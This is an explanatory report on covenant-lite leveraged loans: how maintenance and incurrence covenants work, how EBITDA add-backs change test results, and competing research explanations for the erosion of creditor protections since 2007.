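# Covenant-Lite Lending, the Erosion of Creditor Protections, and the Prospects for Safety Covenants in AI Finance

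## What does a loan covenant do, and what does a covenant-lite loan leave out?

A loan covenant is a promise in a loan contract about what the borrower will do, avoid or maintain. If the borrower breaks it, the lenders gain rights even if no payment has been missed. Companies that already carried a lot of debt once had to promise, among other things, to keep that debt below a set multiple of their earnings, and to prove it every quarter. A covenant-lite loan drops this quarterly test for the investors who hold the main part of the debt. The *Leveraged Loan Primer* from PitchBook, a financial data company, puts the covenant-lite share of widely sold loans above 90%. Whether lenders to AI developers could insist on safety covenants and keep them in the contract depends partly on how lenders came to give up financial ones.

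### Who lends, and on what terms

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company with high debt or a low credit rating, usually BB+ (the highest speculative grade) or below. According to PitchBook, the American market came to about $1.5 trillion in August 2025 and the European market to about €300 billion. Private equity firms, called sponsors, own many of the borrowers. In a leveraged buyout, a sponsor buys a company using debt for half to three quarters of the funds, and sometimes more. The company normally owes that debt, so the sponsor can lose little more than it invested.

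One or more banks arrange the loan by negotiating terms with the borrower and selling parts of the loan to other lenders, a process called syndication. For a new leveraged loan, they collect a fee of 1% to 5%. A loan can have as many as 200 lenders, and one bank stays on as their agent to handle payments and monitor the borrower. Some funds instead lend directly, alone or in a small group, which is called private credit.

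The biggest buyers of syndicated loans are collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs. A CLO is a fund that buys many leveraged loans and sells claims on their payments in layers. The safest layer is paid first, and the riskiest gets whatever remains. Mutual funds that specialize in loans, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds also buy syndicated loans. Traditional lenders such as banks account for only 10–15% of leveraged loan origination, according to *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination* (Becker and Ivashina, 2016).

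Most deals combine two kinds of credit. A revolving credit line, or revolver, lets the borrower draw money, repay it and draw again up to a limit, like a company credit card. Banks usually provide it. A term loan is a lump sum that the borrower takes at the start. When the loan is made for CLOs and funds, the borrower repays it mostly at the end. Interest on both kinds of credit normally floats. The borrower pays a market base rate plus a spread, which is the extra interest that compensates lenders for risk. On a $500 million loan, a spread of four percentage points costs $20 million a year.

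Nearly all leveraged loans are secured by collateral, which is assets that the lenders can claim if the borrower defaults. This legal claim is called a lien. First-lien lenders collect from the collateral before second-lien lenders, who charge a higher spread because they are repaid later. The recovery rate is the share of the debt that lenders get back after a default.

Suppose a company defaults on $500 million of debt and turns out to be worth $400 million. If all the debt is first-lien, the recovery rate is 80%. If $300 million is first-lien and $200 million is second-lien, the first-lien lenders recover everything and the second-lien lenders recover half. The $200 million of second-lien debt is the first-lien lenders' debt cushion, which absorbs losses before they do.

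### The kinds of covenant

Affirmative covenants require the borrower to take certain actions, such as delivering audited accounts, paying taxes and keeping up its insurance. Negative covenants restrict actions such as taking on more debt, granting new liens, selling assets or paying dividends. They usually come with "baskets", which let the borrower do a limited amount of what the covenant restricts without permission.

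A financial covenant sets a numerical limit, most commonly on the borrower's leverage ratio, which is debt divided by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Lenders use EBITDA as a rough measure of a company's capacity to pay. Another common test compares EBITDA with the company's interest bill.

The most important feature of a financial covenant is when it applies. The borrower must meet a maintenance covenant at regular intervals, usually each quarter, regardless of what it has done in the meantime. An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower takes a specified step, such as borrowing more or paying a dividend. De la Bastide and Wagner (2025) point out in *Covenant-Lite Loans* that a struggling company can avoid triggering an incurrence covenant by not taking that step.

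A covenant-lite loan has no maintenance covenant for its term lenders, but it usually keeps incurrence covenants, so the name is slightly misleading. Becker and Ivashina write that these loans have no fewer covenants than others, only weaker enforcement. They are right about the number, but the negative covenants are often looser too. De la Bastide and Wagner describe many covenant-lite loans that let the borrower add unlimited debt if it passes a ratio test when it borrows, where an older contract would have set a dollar cap.

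Berlin, Nini and Yu (2019) found in *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* that revolvers almost always retain financial covenants, even when the term loan beside them has none. This is typically a springing covenant, which is a maintenance covenant that applies only once the borrower has drawn more than a set share of the revolver, commonly 35% to 40% or higher. Latham & Watkins' *The Dynamics of European Covenant Lite* describes the same arrangement in Europe, with one leverage test that benefits only the revolver's lenders. If the borrower fails the test, the banks that provide the revolver decide whether to grant a waiver. The term lenders, who have usually lent far more, must generally wait. In some contracts they can act if the banks have not granted a waiver within 45 to 90 days, but often they can act only if the banks demand repayment of the revolver.

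### One fall in earnings under two contracts

Suppose a company owes $500 million on a term loan and has EBITDA of $100 million a year. Its debt is 5 times EBITDA, and the contract sets the maximum at 6.5 times. The company fails the test if EBITDA falls by more than 23%, to below about $77 million (500 divided by 6.5). Lenders normally allow some room like this by starting from the company's own projections and adding a margin.

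If EBITDA falls to $70 million in a bad year, the ratio rises to 7.1. At 9%, interest is $45 million a year, which the company can still pay, though with little left for taxes and investment.

Under a covenant-heavy loan, one with at least one maintenance covenant, the company is in breach at the end of the quarter. It must ask its lenders for relief even though it has paid everyone on time.

Under a covenant-lite loan with the same 6.5 limit as an incurrence test, the company doesn't have to negotiate with its lenders or pay a fee. It does lose the use of clauses that allow new debt or dividends only while debt is below 6.5 times EBITDA, but many contracts also permit a fixed amount of new borrowing with no test (PitchBook uses $100 million as its illustration). EBITDA could fall further to $50 million, taking debt to 10 times EBITDA, and the term lenders would still have no right to step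 in until the company missed a payment or broke some other promise.

Ivashina (2022) and co-authors found that when leveraged borrowers cross the thresholds in incurrence covenants, the resulting restrictions have sizable real effects long before default. These restrictions can stop a company from making its position worse, but they do not force it to negotiate with its lenders.

A revolver only partly changes this. Suppose the same company also has a $100 million revolver with a covenant that is tested only when more than 40% of the line is drawn. If it has drawn $60 million when the quarter ends, its total debt is $560 million, its ratio is 8, and it has breached its covenant with the banks. A treasurer who expects this and has the cash can avoid the test by repaying $20 million before the test date. Some contracts limit this by requiring the company to pass the test before it can draw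 again.

The formula is simple, as Sidley's *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026) notes, but its practical effect depends on what counts as debt and what counts as EBITDA. If the contract lets the company subtract $50 million of cash from its debt, the ratio at $70 million of EBITDA is 6.4 and there is no breach. If it instead lets the company add $10 million of expected cost savings to EBITDA, the ratio is 6.25, which also avoids a breach. A maintenance covenant with generous definitions can therefore leave lenders little better off than they would be without one.

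### From breach to waiver

In the earlier example of the covenant-heavy loan with strict definitions and EBITDA at $70 million, the company will usually know about the problem before its lenders do. Borrowers that expect to fail a test often ask for relief in advance and pay a fee for it, according to an earlier edition of PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer*.

The sponsor may also have a right to repair the breach with its own money, called an equity cure. Contracts with this right typically add the new money to EBITDA for the test, so about $7 million would be enough here, while getting back to 6.5 times by repaying debt would take $45 million. Lenders often limit how many times a sponsor may use an equity cure, and a sponsor that expects the company to fail the test again next quarter may choose not to use one.

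If the company does not cure the breach, it is in technical default, which means it has broken a term of the loan other than the duty to pay. Missing interest or principal is a payment default, which is more serious. In almost all loans with maintenance covenants, an uncured covenant breach immediately counts as an "event of default", which gives the lenders several remedies. They can usually refuse to lend more under the revolver. They can often charge default interest, commonly two extra percentage points, or $10 million a year if it applies to the whole $500 million. Most important, they can demand full repayment at once (called accelerating the loan) and then pursue the collateral. The default may also trigger defaults under the company's other debts.

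Lenders rarely demand immediate repayment. A company in this condition is unlikely to find $500 million, so the demand would very probably push it into bankruptcy, where the lenders might recover less than if they had waited. The right to demand repayment is valuable mainly for the bargaining power it gives them. The agent bank reviews the company's finances and forecasts and recommends a course of action, and the lenders vote. A simple majority can normally excuse a covenant breach, while changes to the interest rate, the repayment date or the collateral generally require the consent of every lender, or at least a large majority.

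Lenders usually grant a waiver, which excuses the breach, or agree to an amendment, which changes the loan's terms. In return, they may ask for a fee, a higher spread, a partial repayment, more collateral or tighter covenants. In this case, they might raise the limit to 7.5 times for a year in exchange for an extra half a percentage point of interest ($2.5 million) and a ban on dividends.

Lenders often ask for little when a borrower violates a covenant. Tung, in *Do Lenders Still Monitor?* (2021), cites a study of 500 companies' first reported violations, in which lenders granted a waiver and took no further action in 63% of cases. They reduced the available credit in 24% of cases, raised the spread in 15% and took additional collateral in 7%, sometimes doing more than one of these.

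At the other extreme, Tung recounts the case of Krispy Kreme, the American doughnut chain. During an accounting investigation in 2004, the company fell behind on the financial reports it owed its lenders under a $150 million loan agreement. By January 2005 the lenders had cut off further borrowing and were postponing the default date a little at a time, and that month the company announced its chief executive's retirement. He might well have gone anyway, since sales were falling and the accounts were in doubt, but the affirmative covenant requiring financial reports had given the lenders a say in the discussion.

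### Why lenders want a trigger, and what it costs

The standard case for covenants begins with a conflict between a company's owners and its creditors. Lenders receive only interest and principal, however well the business does. Owners keep whatever is left after the debt is paid, and they can lose no more than they invested. This makes bad gambles attractive to owners when the company is close to insolvency.

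Suppose a company owes $500 million and is worth $520 million, so the owners' stake is worth $20 million. The owners can take on a project that will leave the company worth either $800 million or $150 million, with equal odds. The project lowers the company's expected value by $45 million. But it raises the owners' expected stake to $150 million, because they keep $300 million if it succeeds and lose only their $20 million if it fails. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $500 million to $325 million.

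*Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) traces the argument for covenants to earlier work. Jensen and Meckling (1976) held that covenants exist partly to restrain opportunistic managers, and Smith and Warner (1979) argued that they are meant to reduce conflicts between lenders and shareholders. Aghion and Bolton (1992) help to explain why a contract would transfer control at a trigger point as well as list forbidden acts. Nobody can foresee every decision a company will face, but a contract can leave decisions to the owners while the company does well and give them to the creditors once a measurable indicator turns bad.

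A maintenance covenant fits that description closely. Lawyers can write a negative covenant only against gambles they have foreseen, but a quarterly leverage test gives lenders a say after earnings fall, whatever the owners plan to do. It also serves as an early warning, because at $70 million of EBITDA there is still a business to repair and collateral to protect, and there may be much less of both by the time the borrower misses a payment.

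Covenants can burden borrowers in several ways. After a breach, managers spend time on negotiations that they could have spent on the business, and suppliers may tighten their credit if the breach becomes public. A sponsor may even lose the company to investors who bought its debt in order to take control. Companies in no real danger also breach covenants. In the sample that Griffin and colleagues assembled, more than half of violations led to no consequential change in the loan. Companies also act to avoid breaches. Tung describes research that found unusually few quarters in which borrowers had narrowly failed a test and unusually many in which they had narrowly passed, which could reflect careful management or careful accounting.

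In principle, a borrower that accepts tighter covenants gets cheaper credit, and Tung cites evidence that the two have gone together. De la Bastide and Wagner doubt that the saving is large. They say borrowers pay little or no extra interest on a covenant-lite loan and give up little else. They see less benefit for lenders, who may earn a slightly higher yield. Lenders might also be repaid more if leaving a struggling company alone sometimes helps it recover, but De la Bastide and Wagner regard that benefit as highly theoretical.

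## How did maintenance covenants disappear from leveraged loans?

Until the mid-2000s almost every leveraged loan had maintenance covenants. Covenant-lite loans, which lack them, grew rapidly in the credit boom before the financial crisis. Becker and Ivashina put the covenant-lite share of new leveraged loans at 25% in the second quarter of 2007. New covenant-lite lending disappeared in 2008.

Covenant-lite lending came back in 2009 and had passed its 2007 peak by the end of 2012. In 2015 it made up 70% of new leveraged loans, and PitchBook now puts its share of widely sold loans above 90%. Both this surge and the one that peaked in 2007 coincided with peaks in the share of loans bought by funds rather than banks, though the timing alone doesn't show what caused what.

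Maintenance covenants could disappear through refinancing, without lenders removing them from existing contracts. A company with a covenant-heavy loan could take out a covenant-lite one and use the money to repay the old lenders. Refinancing accounted for 78% of the money raised through European leveraged loans in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *European High Yield, Leveraged Loan, and Private Credit Report* (2026) from AFME, a trade body for Europe's large banks. When refinancing is that common, a change in the terms of new loans soon reaches companies that first borrowed on the old terms.

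### Why published shares differ

Published estimates of the covenant-lite share for the same year can differ widely, partly because some are measured by number of loans and others by dollar value. Becker and Ivashina report that covenant-lite loans made up 43% of new leveraged loans by number and 54% by value in the first quarter of 2014, so the average covenant-lite loan was more than one and a half times as large as the average covenant-heavy one.

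Some figures give the covenant-lite share of new loans, and others give the share of all outstanding loans, which changes more slowly. Suppose investors hold $1,000 billion of loans, of which 20% are covenant-lite. Over a year, borrowers replace $300 billion of these loans, also 20% covenant-lite, with new loans that are 70% covenant-lite. The covenant-lite share of outstanding loans rises only to 35%. The same lag occurs when covenant-lite lending falls. Covenant-lite loans vanished from new lending in 2008, but investors still held many from 2006 and 2007.

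One deal can also contain several loans with different terms. Badoer, Emin and James (2023), in *Contracting Costs, Covenant-Lite Lending, and Reputational Capital*, report the percentage of deals with at least one covenant-lite loan. That method counts a deal with a $300 million covenant-lite term loan and a $100 million covenant-heavy one as covenant-lite, although only half of its loans and three quarters of its dollars are. The choice of database matters too. Becker and Ivashina took their labels from S&P's leveraged loan data because they found the covenant-lite marker unreliable in DealScan, a widely used database of syndicated loans.

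How a definition treats springing covenants probably makes the biggest difference to the measured share of covenant-lite loans. Moody's, the ratings agency, counts a loan as covenant-lite if its only financial covenant is a springing one, as InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody's says* (2025) explains. AFME does the same. A stricter definition that allowed no lender in the deal a financial covenant would produce a very low share, because revolvers almost always keep one. Moody's definition is more useful to term lenders, who usually cannot enforce the revolver's covenant.

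"Covenant-loose" has more than one meaning. AFME calls a loan "cov-loose" if it has one or two maintenance covenants, however strict. Private credit lawyers use "covenant-loose" for a loan whose maintenance covenant is so lenient that the borrower is unlikely to breach it.

### Sponsors, Europe and private credit

Sponsor-owned companies moved to covenant-lite loans sooner than other borrowers. Badoer and colleagues found that by the end of 2018, covenant-lite deals dominated among sponsor-owned companies, while covenant-heavy deals were still the most common among the rest.

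Most syndicated borrowers without private equity sponsors have probably switched to covenant-lite loans since then. Suppose these companies take 30% of syndicated loans, and 90% of all syndicated loans are covenant-lite. Even if the other 10% all went to companies without sponsors, two thirds of those companies' loans would still be covenant-lite. However, InvestmentNews reports that almost three quarters of the covenant-lite borrowers that Moody's rates have private equity owners.

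Europe's leveraged loan market is now much like that of the United States. According to AFME, 95% of European leveraged loans were covenant-lite in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining 5% had a single maintenance covenant, on leverage.

Private credit funds still include maintenance covenants in most of their European loans. In the first quarter of 2026, only 11% of European direct lending deals were covenant-lite, while 47% had one covenant and 42% had two or more. The covenant-lite share was 4% among companies with EBITDA below €50 million, so it must have been higher than 11% among larger ones. Including these loans lowers the covenant-lite share for the whole market. Weighting AFME's shares for the two markets by the money each lent in early 2026 gives about 75% for Europe as a whole. This estimate is rough because the shares count deals rather than money and come from different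 quarters.

American private credit has quickly followed the syndicated market toward covenant-lite loans, at least for larger companies. Montgomery and Lyon (2026), in *Lending & Secured Finance 2026*, analyze the private credit deals that their law firm, Proskauer Rose, closed each year, including 461 in 2025. The covenant-lite share of deals for borrowers with EBITDA above $50 million rose from 10% in 2023 to 38% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. They caution that one firm's deals may not represent the market.

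The covenant-lite label may also mean less in private credit, where the same fund often provides both the revolver and the term loan. That fund can enforce a springing covenant itself, but only once the company has drawn enough on the revolver.

### The tests that remained

Loans that kept maintenance covenants also came to have fewer of them. AFME classifies a European loan as "traditional" only if it has three or four maintenance covenants, and its figures for the second quarter of 2025 imply that no loans met that definition.

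The remaining covenants often allow more headroom, which is how far a company's results can fall before it fails a test. Among the larger private credit deals in Montgomery and Lyon's data, 42% in 2025 were covenant-loose in the lawyers' sense. That was down from 71% in 2022, but mainly because more borrowers had dropped the quarterly test altogether. If no deal belongs to both groups, covenant-lite and covenant-loose deals together rose from 64% of the total in 2023 to 90% in 2025, leaving only about one large borrower in ten with a maintenance covenant it might breach in a moderately bad year.

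Headroom can also widen after the loan is made. Older contracts often lowered the maximum leverage ratio in steps to push the company to reduce its debt relative to its earnings. The company in the earlier example, with $500 million of debt and a limit of 6.5 times EBITDA, could lose 23% of its $100 million of EBITDA before breaching the limit. If EBITDA first grows to $125 million and the limit stays at 6.5, EBITDA can then fall by 38% before a breach. If the contract has meanwhile lowered the limit to 5.25, a 24% fall causes a breach, so the lenders have about as much warning as they had at the start. Among the private credit loans with a leverage covenant in Montgomery and Lyon's data, the share with five or more such steps fell from 24% in 2023 to 11% in 2025.

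Incurrence covenants also loosened, and their baskets grew. *Loan Covenant Trends April 2026* (Miller, 2026) cites averages from Covenant Review, a research firm, for new American loans. In the second quarter of 2017, the general baskets allowed new debt of at least 1.61 times EBITDA on the day the loan closed. By the first quarter of 2026, they allowed at least 3.32 times. For a company with EBITDA of $100 million, that is an increase from $161 million to $332 million. Over the same period, the baskets for dividends and similar payments to owners grew from 0.36 to 0.99 times EBITDA.

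Lenders have recently regained a little protection. 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) finds that the headroom in ratio tests for adding first-lien debt narrowed from 0.46 times EBITDA in the second half of 2025 to 0.28 times in the first half of 2026. *Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026), from the American loan trade association LSTA, also describes a slight improvement in Covenant Review's average score for lender protections in the second quarter. Both changes are small after almost a decade of loosening, and neither brings back quarterly tests.

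### How add-backs turn a failed test into a pass

Covenants rarely use the EBITDA in a company's accounts. The loan contract has its own definition, which lets the company add back certain items. Some of these are costs the company has paid but does not expect to repeat, such as severance pay after a factory closure. There is a reasonable case for adding these back, since lenders want to know what the business earns in a normal year. Adding cost savings that the company expects but has not yet achieved is harder to defend. Miller reports that in the first quarter of 2026, 18% of new loans let companies count savings they expected to achieve up to 36 months ahead.

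Suppose EBITDA at the company with $500 million of debt has fallen to $55 million. The company has spent $4 million closing a factory, and its managers say a new plan will save $25 million a year. The table applies the limit of 6.5 times EBITDA under five definitions.

| What counts as EBITDA | EBITDA for the test | Debt divided by EBITDA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure in the accounts | $55 million | 9.1 | Fail |
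| Plus the $4 million closure cost | $59 million | 8.5 | Fail |
| Plus savings of up to 25% of that $59 million | $73.8 million | 6.8 | Fail |
| Plus savings of up to 25% of EBITDA including the savings | $78.7 million | 6.4 | Pass |
| Plus all $25 million of savings, with no cap | $84 million | 6.0 | Pass |

Two of these definitions have a 25% cap, but the company passes under one and fails under the other. The only difference is whether the contract calculates the cap before or after adding the savings. An investor skimming the terms could easily miss it.

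The business is equally weak in all five cases. After paying $45 million of interest, it has $10 million of its actual EBITDA left for taxes and investment. But if it passes the covenant test, it doesn't have to ask for a waiver, and no breach appears in statistics on covenant violations.

Generous definitions also make a company look less indebted on the day it borrows. Montgomery and Lyon report average opening leverage of 5.1 times EBITDA in their 2025 deals, up from 4.6 in 2023, and warn that looser definitions make such ratios appear lower. When lenders negotiate a cap on expected savings, it typically covers only savings from later acquisitions and restructurings, and usually not those from the acquisition that the loan itself funds.

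It is less clear that definitions have become steadily looser. In Miller's data, the share of new loans with no cap on expected savings shows no clear trend. It was 30% in the second quarter of 2017, 63% in early 2018, 8% in the third quarter of 2022, 45% at the end of 2025 and 32% in early 2026. In private credit, among the larger borrowers in Montgomery and Lyon's data, the share of deals that capped add-backs for one-off expenses rose from 25% in 2020 to 61% in 2023, then fell to 26% in 2025.

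Bargaining power seems to matter more than the year. Over the 12 months to March 2026, 62% of loans to companies with large sponsors had no cap on expected savings, against 34% for those with other sponsors and 32% for those with none. Lenders can also get a cap when money is scarce. In March 2026, when investors were nervous, the chemicals company Arclin agreed to limit its adjustments to 25% while selling a $1.4 billion loan. It also had to sell the loan at 92 cents on the dollar, down from the 98 it first proposed.

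A high EBITDA figure clearly allows a company to do more now than it did in 2017. Most contracts used to set a fixed dollar limit on the debt a borrower could add without passing a ratio test, but now the limit is usually a dollar sum or a percentage of EBITDA, whichever is greater. Miller's figures show the percentage option in 34% of new loans in the second quarter of 2017 and 86% in the first quarter of 2026, and the most common setting is 100% of EBITDA. Suppose a company borrowed when its EBITDA was $100 million, and its contract set the limit at $100 million or 100% of EBITDA, whichever is greater. If the company later adds $25 million of expected savings to its EBITDA, it can borrow $125 million without a test, even if its actual earnings have not changed.

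## Did competition among lenders cause it?

Covenant-lite lending grew while loan funds were taking in large amounts of money, and it vanished in 2008 after the market for new CLOs had shut down. Competition is the obvious explanation, because lenders had more cash than deals and borrowers could ask for looser terms. American bank regulators broadly took this view. *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms* (Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri, 2023) quotes an official review from 2015 in which the regulators blamed weak loan terms partly on "aggressive competition and market liquidity".

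Competition doesn't by itself explain why lenders gave up covenants, because lenders can also compete on price. A fund that badly wants a deal could accept a lower spread and keep the quarterly test. Jeremy Stein, then a Federal Reserve governor, suggested in 2013 why fund managers might prefer to give up the test. As Becker and Ivashina summarize his argument, investors can see a fund's yield and performance benchmarks include it, but control rights are harder to see and the benchmarks omit them.

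For example, if a covenant is worth 0.5 percentage points a year to lenders and a manager gives it up for 0.3 points of extra spread, the fund's investors are worse off. The manager will still look better than rivals until borrowers start to default. Economists call this reaching for yield.

Lenders may also have had good reasons other than competition to drop covenants. The new lenders may have been too scattered to use covenants well, banks may have wanted loans that were easier to sell, or sponsors may have earned enough trust to borrow without quarterly tests. To the extent that these explanations are right, lenders gave up less than it seems.

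### What happened to the price

Another possibility is that lenders changed very little and borrowers wanted covenant-lite loans more after the financial crisis. Research cited in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides by Chodorow-Reich (2021), found that among companies that breached covenants during the crisis, even the healthier ones lost credit if their lender was in trouble. A finance director who had watched that happen might well pay extra to avoid quarterly tests.

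Becker and Ivashina tested this idea using the price of covenant-lite terms, meaning the extra spread a borrower pays compared with a similar borrower whose loan has maintenance covenants. As covenant-lite lending grew, this price should have risen if borrowers wanted these terms more and lenders had not changed, and fallen if the main change was that lenders had become more willing to offer them.

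The premium on covenant-lite loans fell between late 2009 and 2014. In the first half of that period, new covenant-lite loans had an average spread of about 6.15 percentage points, against 4.68 for covenant-heavy loans, a gap of about one and a half points. In the second half, the averages were 4.45 and 4.36, a gap of about a tenth of a point. Part of this decline may reflect stronger companies taking up covenant-lite loans. But after adjusting for the size, rating and purpose of each loan, Becker and Ivashina still found that the premium had fallen by about half a point.

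They then looked at companies that were refinancing and compared each one's new spread with its old one. At first, companies that switched from a covenant-heavy loan to a covenant-lite one paid about 0.7 percentage points more than those that took another covenant-heavy loan, or $3.5 million a year on a $500 million loan. By the second half of the period, companies that switched paid nothing extra.

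These prices show that the main change was on the lenders' side. Becker and Ivashina go slightly too far in concluding that the prices rule out borrowers' demand as the explanation, because demand could also have grown, as long as lenders' willingness grew faster.

They don't show why lenders became more willing. Either an overheated market or an influx of lenders with little use for covenants would push the price down. The fall to zero also fits poorly with the simplest version of Stein's argument, since a manager who gives up a covenant for yield should get some. Perhaps managers wanted leveraged loans in general, which still paid high spreads by historical standards, and accepted whatever terms came with them. If enough managers place no value on a covenant, competition among them will eliminate whatever borrowers would have paid to avoid it.

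### Too many lenders to negotiate

Lenders benefit from a covenant breach mainly because it starts a negotiation. Large groups of lenders find it hard to negotiate, and Becker and Ivashina think this difficulty is the main reason maintenance covenants disappeared. They count 74 fund managers in the leveraged loan market in 2000 and 307 in 2007. The number fell by almost half after the CLO market shut down, then reached 316 by mid-2014.

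Many of these managers have little time for any one borrower. Becker and Ivashina cite a Fidelity fund for risky corporate bonds that had 594 holdings and a single manager in December 2014. A manager with that many holdings can't study every request for a waiver. Bonds have long lacked maintenance covenants, and Becker and Ivashina argue that loan contracts became more like bonds as the owners of loans became more like bondholders.

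Lenders may also want different things from a negotiation. A CLO manager's pay usually depends on the riskiest layer of the fund, which may gain if lenders delay a restructuring. A mutual fund has no such layers, but its manager has to worry about investors withdrawing their money. Mutual funds held roughly 10% of new leveraged loans in 2006 and 27% by the end of 2013, so such disagreements probably became more likely. If lenders expect to disagree after a breach, they may prefer a contract that makes a breach less likely.

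Becker and Ivashina found that the covenant-lite share rose after money flowed into CLOs and loan mutual funds, and that the price of covenant-lite terms fell. Together the two inflows explain about half of the variation in the covenant-lite share over time. A one-standard-deviation increase in CLO inflows ($4.3 billion) was followed by a monthly covenant-lite share about 7.8 percentage points higher. For mutual fund inflows, a one-standard-deviation increase was followed by a share 2.1 points higher.

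The study also compared loans issued in the same month, which removes the effect of general market conditions. Each additional mutual fund among a loan's original lenders was associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance that the loan was covenant-lite, and each additional CLO with a 1.7-point higher chance. When CLOs and mutual funds held comparable amounts, the chance was about 25 points higher, though the sample contained few such loans.

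Billett, Elkamhi, Popov and Pungaliya (2016) offer a related explanation that depends on how much of the loan banks keep. In their model, banks are better than funds at enforcing covenants, and they care more about a borrower's long-term health because they hope to do more business with it. When banks keep little of the loan, they have little reason to enforce its covenants. The model assumes that funds of the same type can agree among themselves without difficulty, so the number of funds holding a loan shouldn't matter. Becker and Ivashina compared the number of funds with the share of the loan they held, and the number seemed to matter more. This favors their own theory, although the two explanations are compatible.

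The ownership results do not show that scattered lenders caused covenants to disappear. Arrangers set a loan's terms before they know exactly who will buy it, and funds with little time for monitoring may simply choose loans that need less of it. Becker and Ivashina acknowledge this. They found that mutual funds with more holdings tended to put more of their money into covenant-lite loans, which is consistent with either explanation.

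The evidence from inflows has a bigger weakness. Money flowing into loan funds increases the number of lenders, as Becker and Ivashina's theory requires, but it also increases the money available for the same deals. They tried to separate the two effects by adding other signs of an overheated market to their regressions, such as how quickly arrangers sold new loans and the price at which those loans first traded. These had weak and inconsistent links to covenant-lite lending. But if overheating shows up mainly as inflows, its effect will still appear in the regressions as an effect of the investor base. Becker and Ivashina say their results do not reject overheating, and that the inflows may themselves have had irrational causes.

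One of their smaller tests suggests that funds still cared about some loan terms. For 355 loans, they had ratings of how strictly the contract limited new debt, liens, payments to owners and asset sales, and loans with more fund ownership were no weaker on these points. But the ratings came mostly from the last years of their sample, and the baskets in new loans have grown a great deal since 2017. Funds already owned most leveraged loans by then, so the arrival of a new kind of lender is a less convincing explanation for the later loosening.

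### Loans made to be sold

Banks that arrange leveraged loans have their own reasons to prefer covenant-lite terms. After the financial crisis, regulators made it harder for banks to keep leveraged loans on their books. Prilmeier and Stulz (2026), in *The Cov-lite Liquidity Advantage*, argue that banks responded by arranging more covenant-lite loans because these are easier to sell.

They found that the covenant-lite share rose more at banks under stricter regulation. It also rose more at banks that had failed a stress test, a regulator's estimate of how a bank would fare in a severe downturn, and at banks that looked more vulnerable in the test's harshest scenario.

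A covenant-lite loan is probably easier to sell because the seller has less of an information advantage and the buyer has fewer decisions to make. When a loan has quarterly tests, lenders close to the borrower may know that a breach is coming, and an outsider may suspect that this is why they are selling. Prilmeier and Stulz found that the ease of selling lowers the spread on covenant-lite loans. The effect is larger for private companies, which usually publish less about themselves.

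Covenant-lite loans also offer a legal advantage over bonds. Prilmeier and Stulz (2019), in *Securities Laws, Bank Monitoring, and the Choice Between Cov-lite Loans and Bonds*, point out that securities laws do not apply to these loans, so a company can sell one to investors without registering it with the American securities regulator. A company that might otherwise have issued bonds can borrow from much the same investors with less paperwork and legal risk. They found that this advantage helps explain covenant-lite loans' large share of the market.

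Bank regulation may also have had an indirect effect. *Evolution of Debt Financing toward Less Regulated Financial Intermediaries* attributes the shift from banks to other lenders mainly to tighter bank rules after the crisis and to lenders' efforts to avoid them. If that is right, regulation helped create the scattered ownership that Becker and Ivashina emphasize.

Post-crisis regulation cannot have started covenant-lite lending, because covenant-lite loans already made up a quarter of new leveraged loans in 2007. It may help explain how far the lending went beyond that peak. The same objection applies to the idea that borrowers learned to fear covenants during the crisis. The banks with weak stress test results may also simply have been aggressive lenders that would have loosened terms under any rules.

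### Sponsors with a reputation to lose

Lenders may not need a quarterly test if the sponsor has strong reasons to treat them well. In a model by Badoer and colleagues, a sponsor can take money out of a struggling company at the lenders' expense, but lenders who see this will be less willing to finance its next acquisition. A sponsor that expects many profitable deals would therefore lose a lot by doing this.

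Suppose a sponsor could extract $30 million from a failing company. If it expects to make ten more acquisitions, and good access to loans is worth $10 million to it on each, its reputation with lenders is worth about $100 million, too much to risk for $30 million. If it plans only two more, its reputation is worth about $20 million and it would gain by taking the money, so its lenders have more reason to insist on covenants.

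In the model, covenants also protect lenders, but earnings are an imperfect sign of trouble. A sound company will sometimes fail a test, and its lenders may then force it to close or sell parts of the business worth keeping. Lenders charge a higher spread for that risk. A trusted sponsor can avoid the extra charge by borrowing without covenants, so its loans should be cheaper. The less accurate the tests are, the less trusted a sponsor needs to be for borrowing without covenants to make sense.

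Badoer and colleagues tested these predictions on loans for buyouts and other acquisitions between 2005 and 2018. The average sponsor did 1.89 leveraged loan deals a year, compared with 0.52 for the average company without a sponsor, so sponsors had more reason to care what lenders thought of them. They measured a sponsor's reputation by its funds' returns relative to those of similar funds and by its share of the leveraged loan market. Sponsors that scored higher on these measures were more likely to get covenant-lite loans.

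Sponsors also became less likely to get covenant-lite loans after a setback, such as defaults among the companies they owned or a rise in the share of their funds with bottom-quartile returns. Some of these tests compared each sponsor only with itself at other times, so fixed differences between sponsors cannot explain the result.

Covenant-lite loans also had spreads 0.43 to 0.65 percentage points lower than other loans to borrowers with the same credit rating. That saves the borrower between $2.15 million and $3.25 million a year on a $500 million loan. The study found similar recovery rates on the two kinds of loan after bankruptcy, as the model predicts.

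Reputation is a good explanation of which sponsors got covenant-lite loans at a given time, but a weaker explanation of the trend toward them, because it's hard to believe that sponsors have become that much more trustworthy since 2007. When nearly every sponsor can borrow this way, those with poor records must often be able to as well.

The measures of reputation also overlap with bargaining power. A sponsor with a large share of the market brings banks a lot of business, and a bank may drop a covenant to keep that business whether or not it trusts the sponsor. After a run of bad results, fewer banks may compete for the sponsor's next deal, which would weaken its bargaining position. Badoer and colleagues accept that reputation can operate alongside other causes, including investors' appetite for yield.

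### Regulators push back on banks alone

In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the three main American bank regulators, issued guidance on leveraged lending. They feared that competition was eroding lending standards and told banks to check, among other things, that borrowers could reduce their debt over a reasonable period. Examiners would commonly accept the ability to repay half of total debt within five to seven years as evidence of this.

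The *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (Federal Register, 2013) did not ban covenant-lite loans. When one commenter asked for tighter controls on them, the agencies replied that such loans "may have a place" in the market and would get no separate treatment, but that examiners would review them closely.

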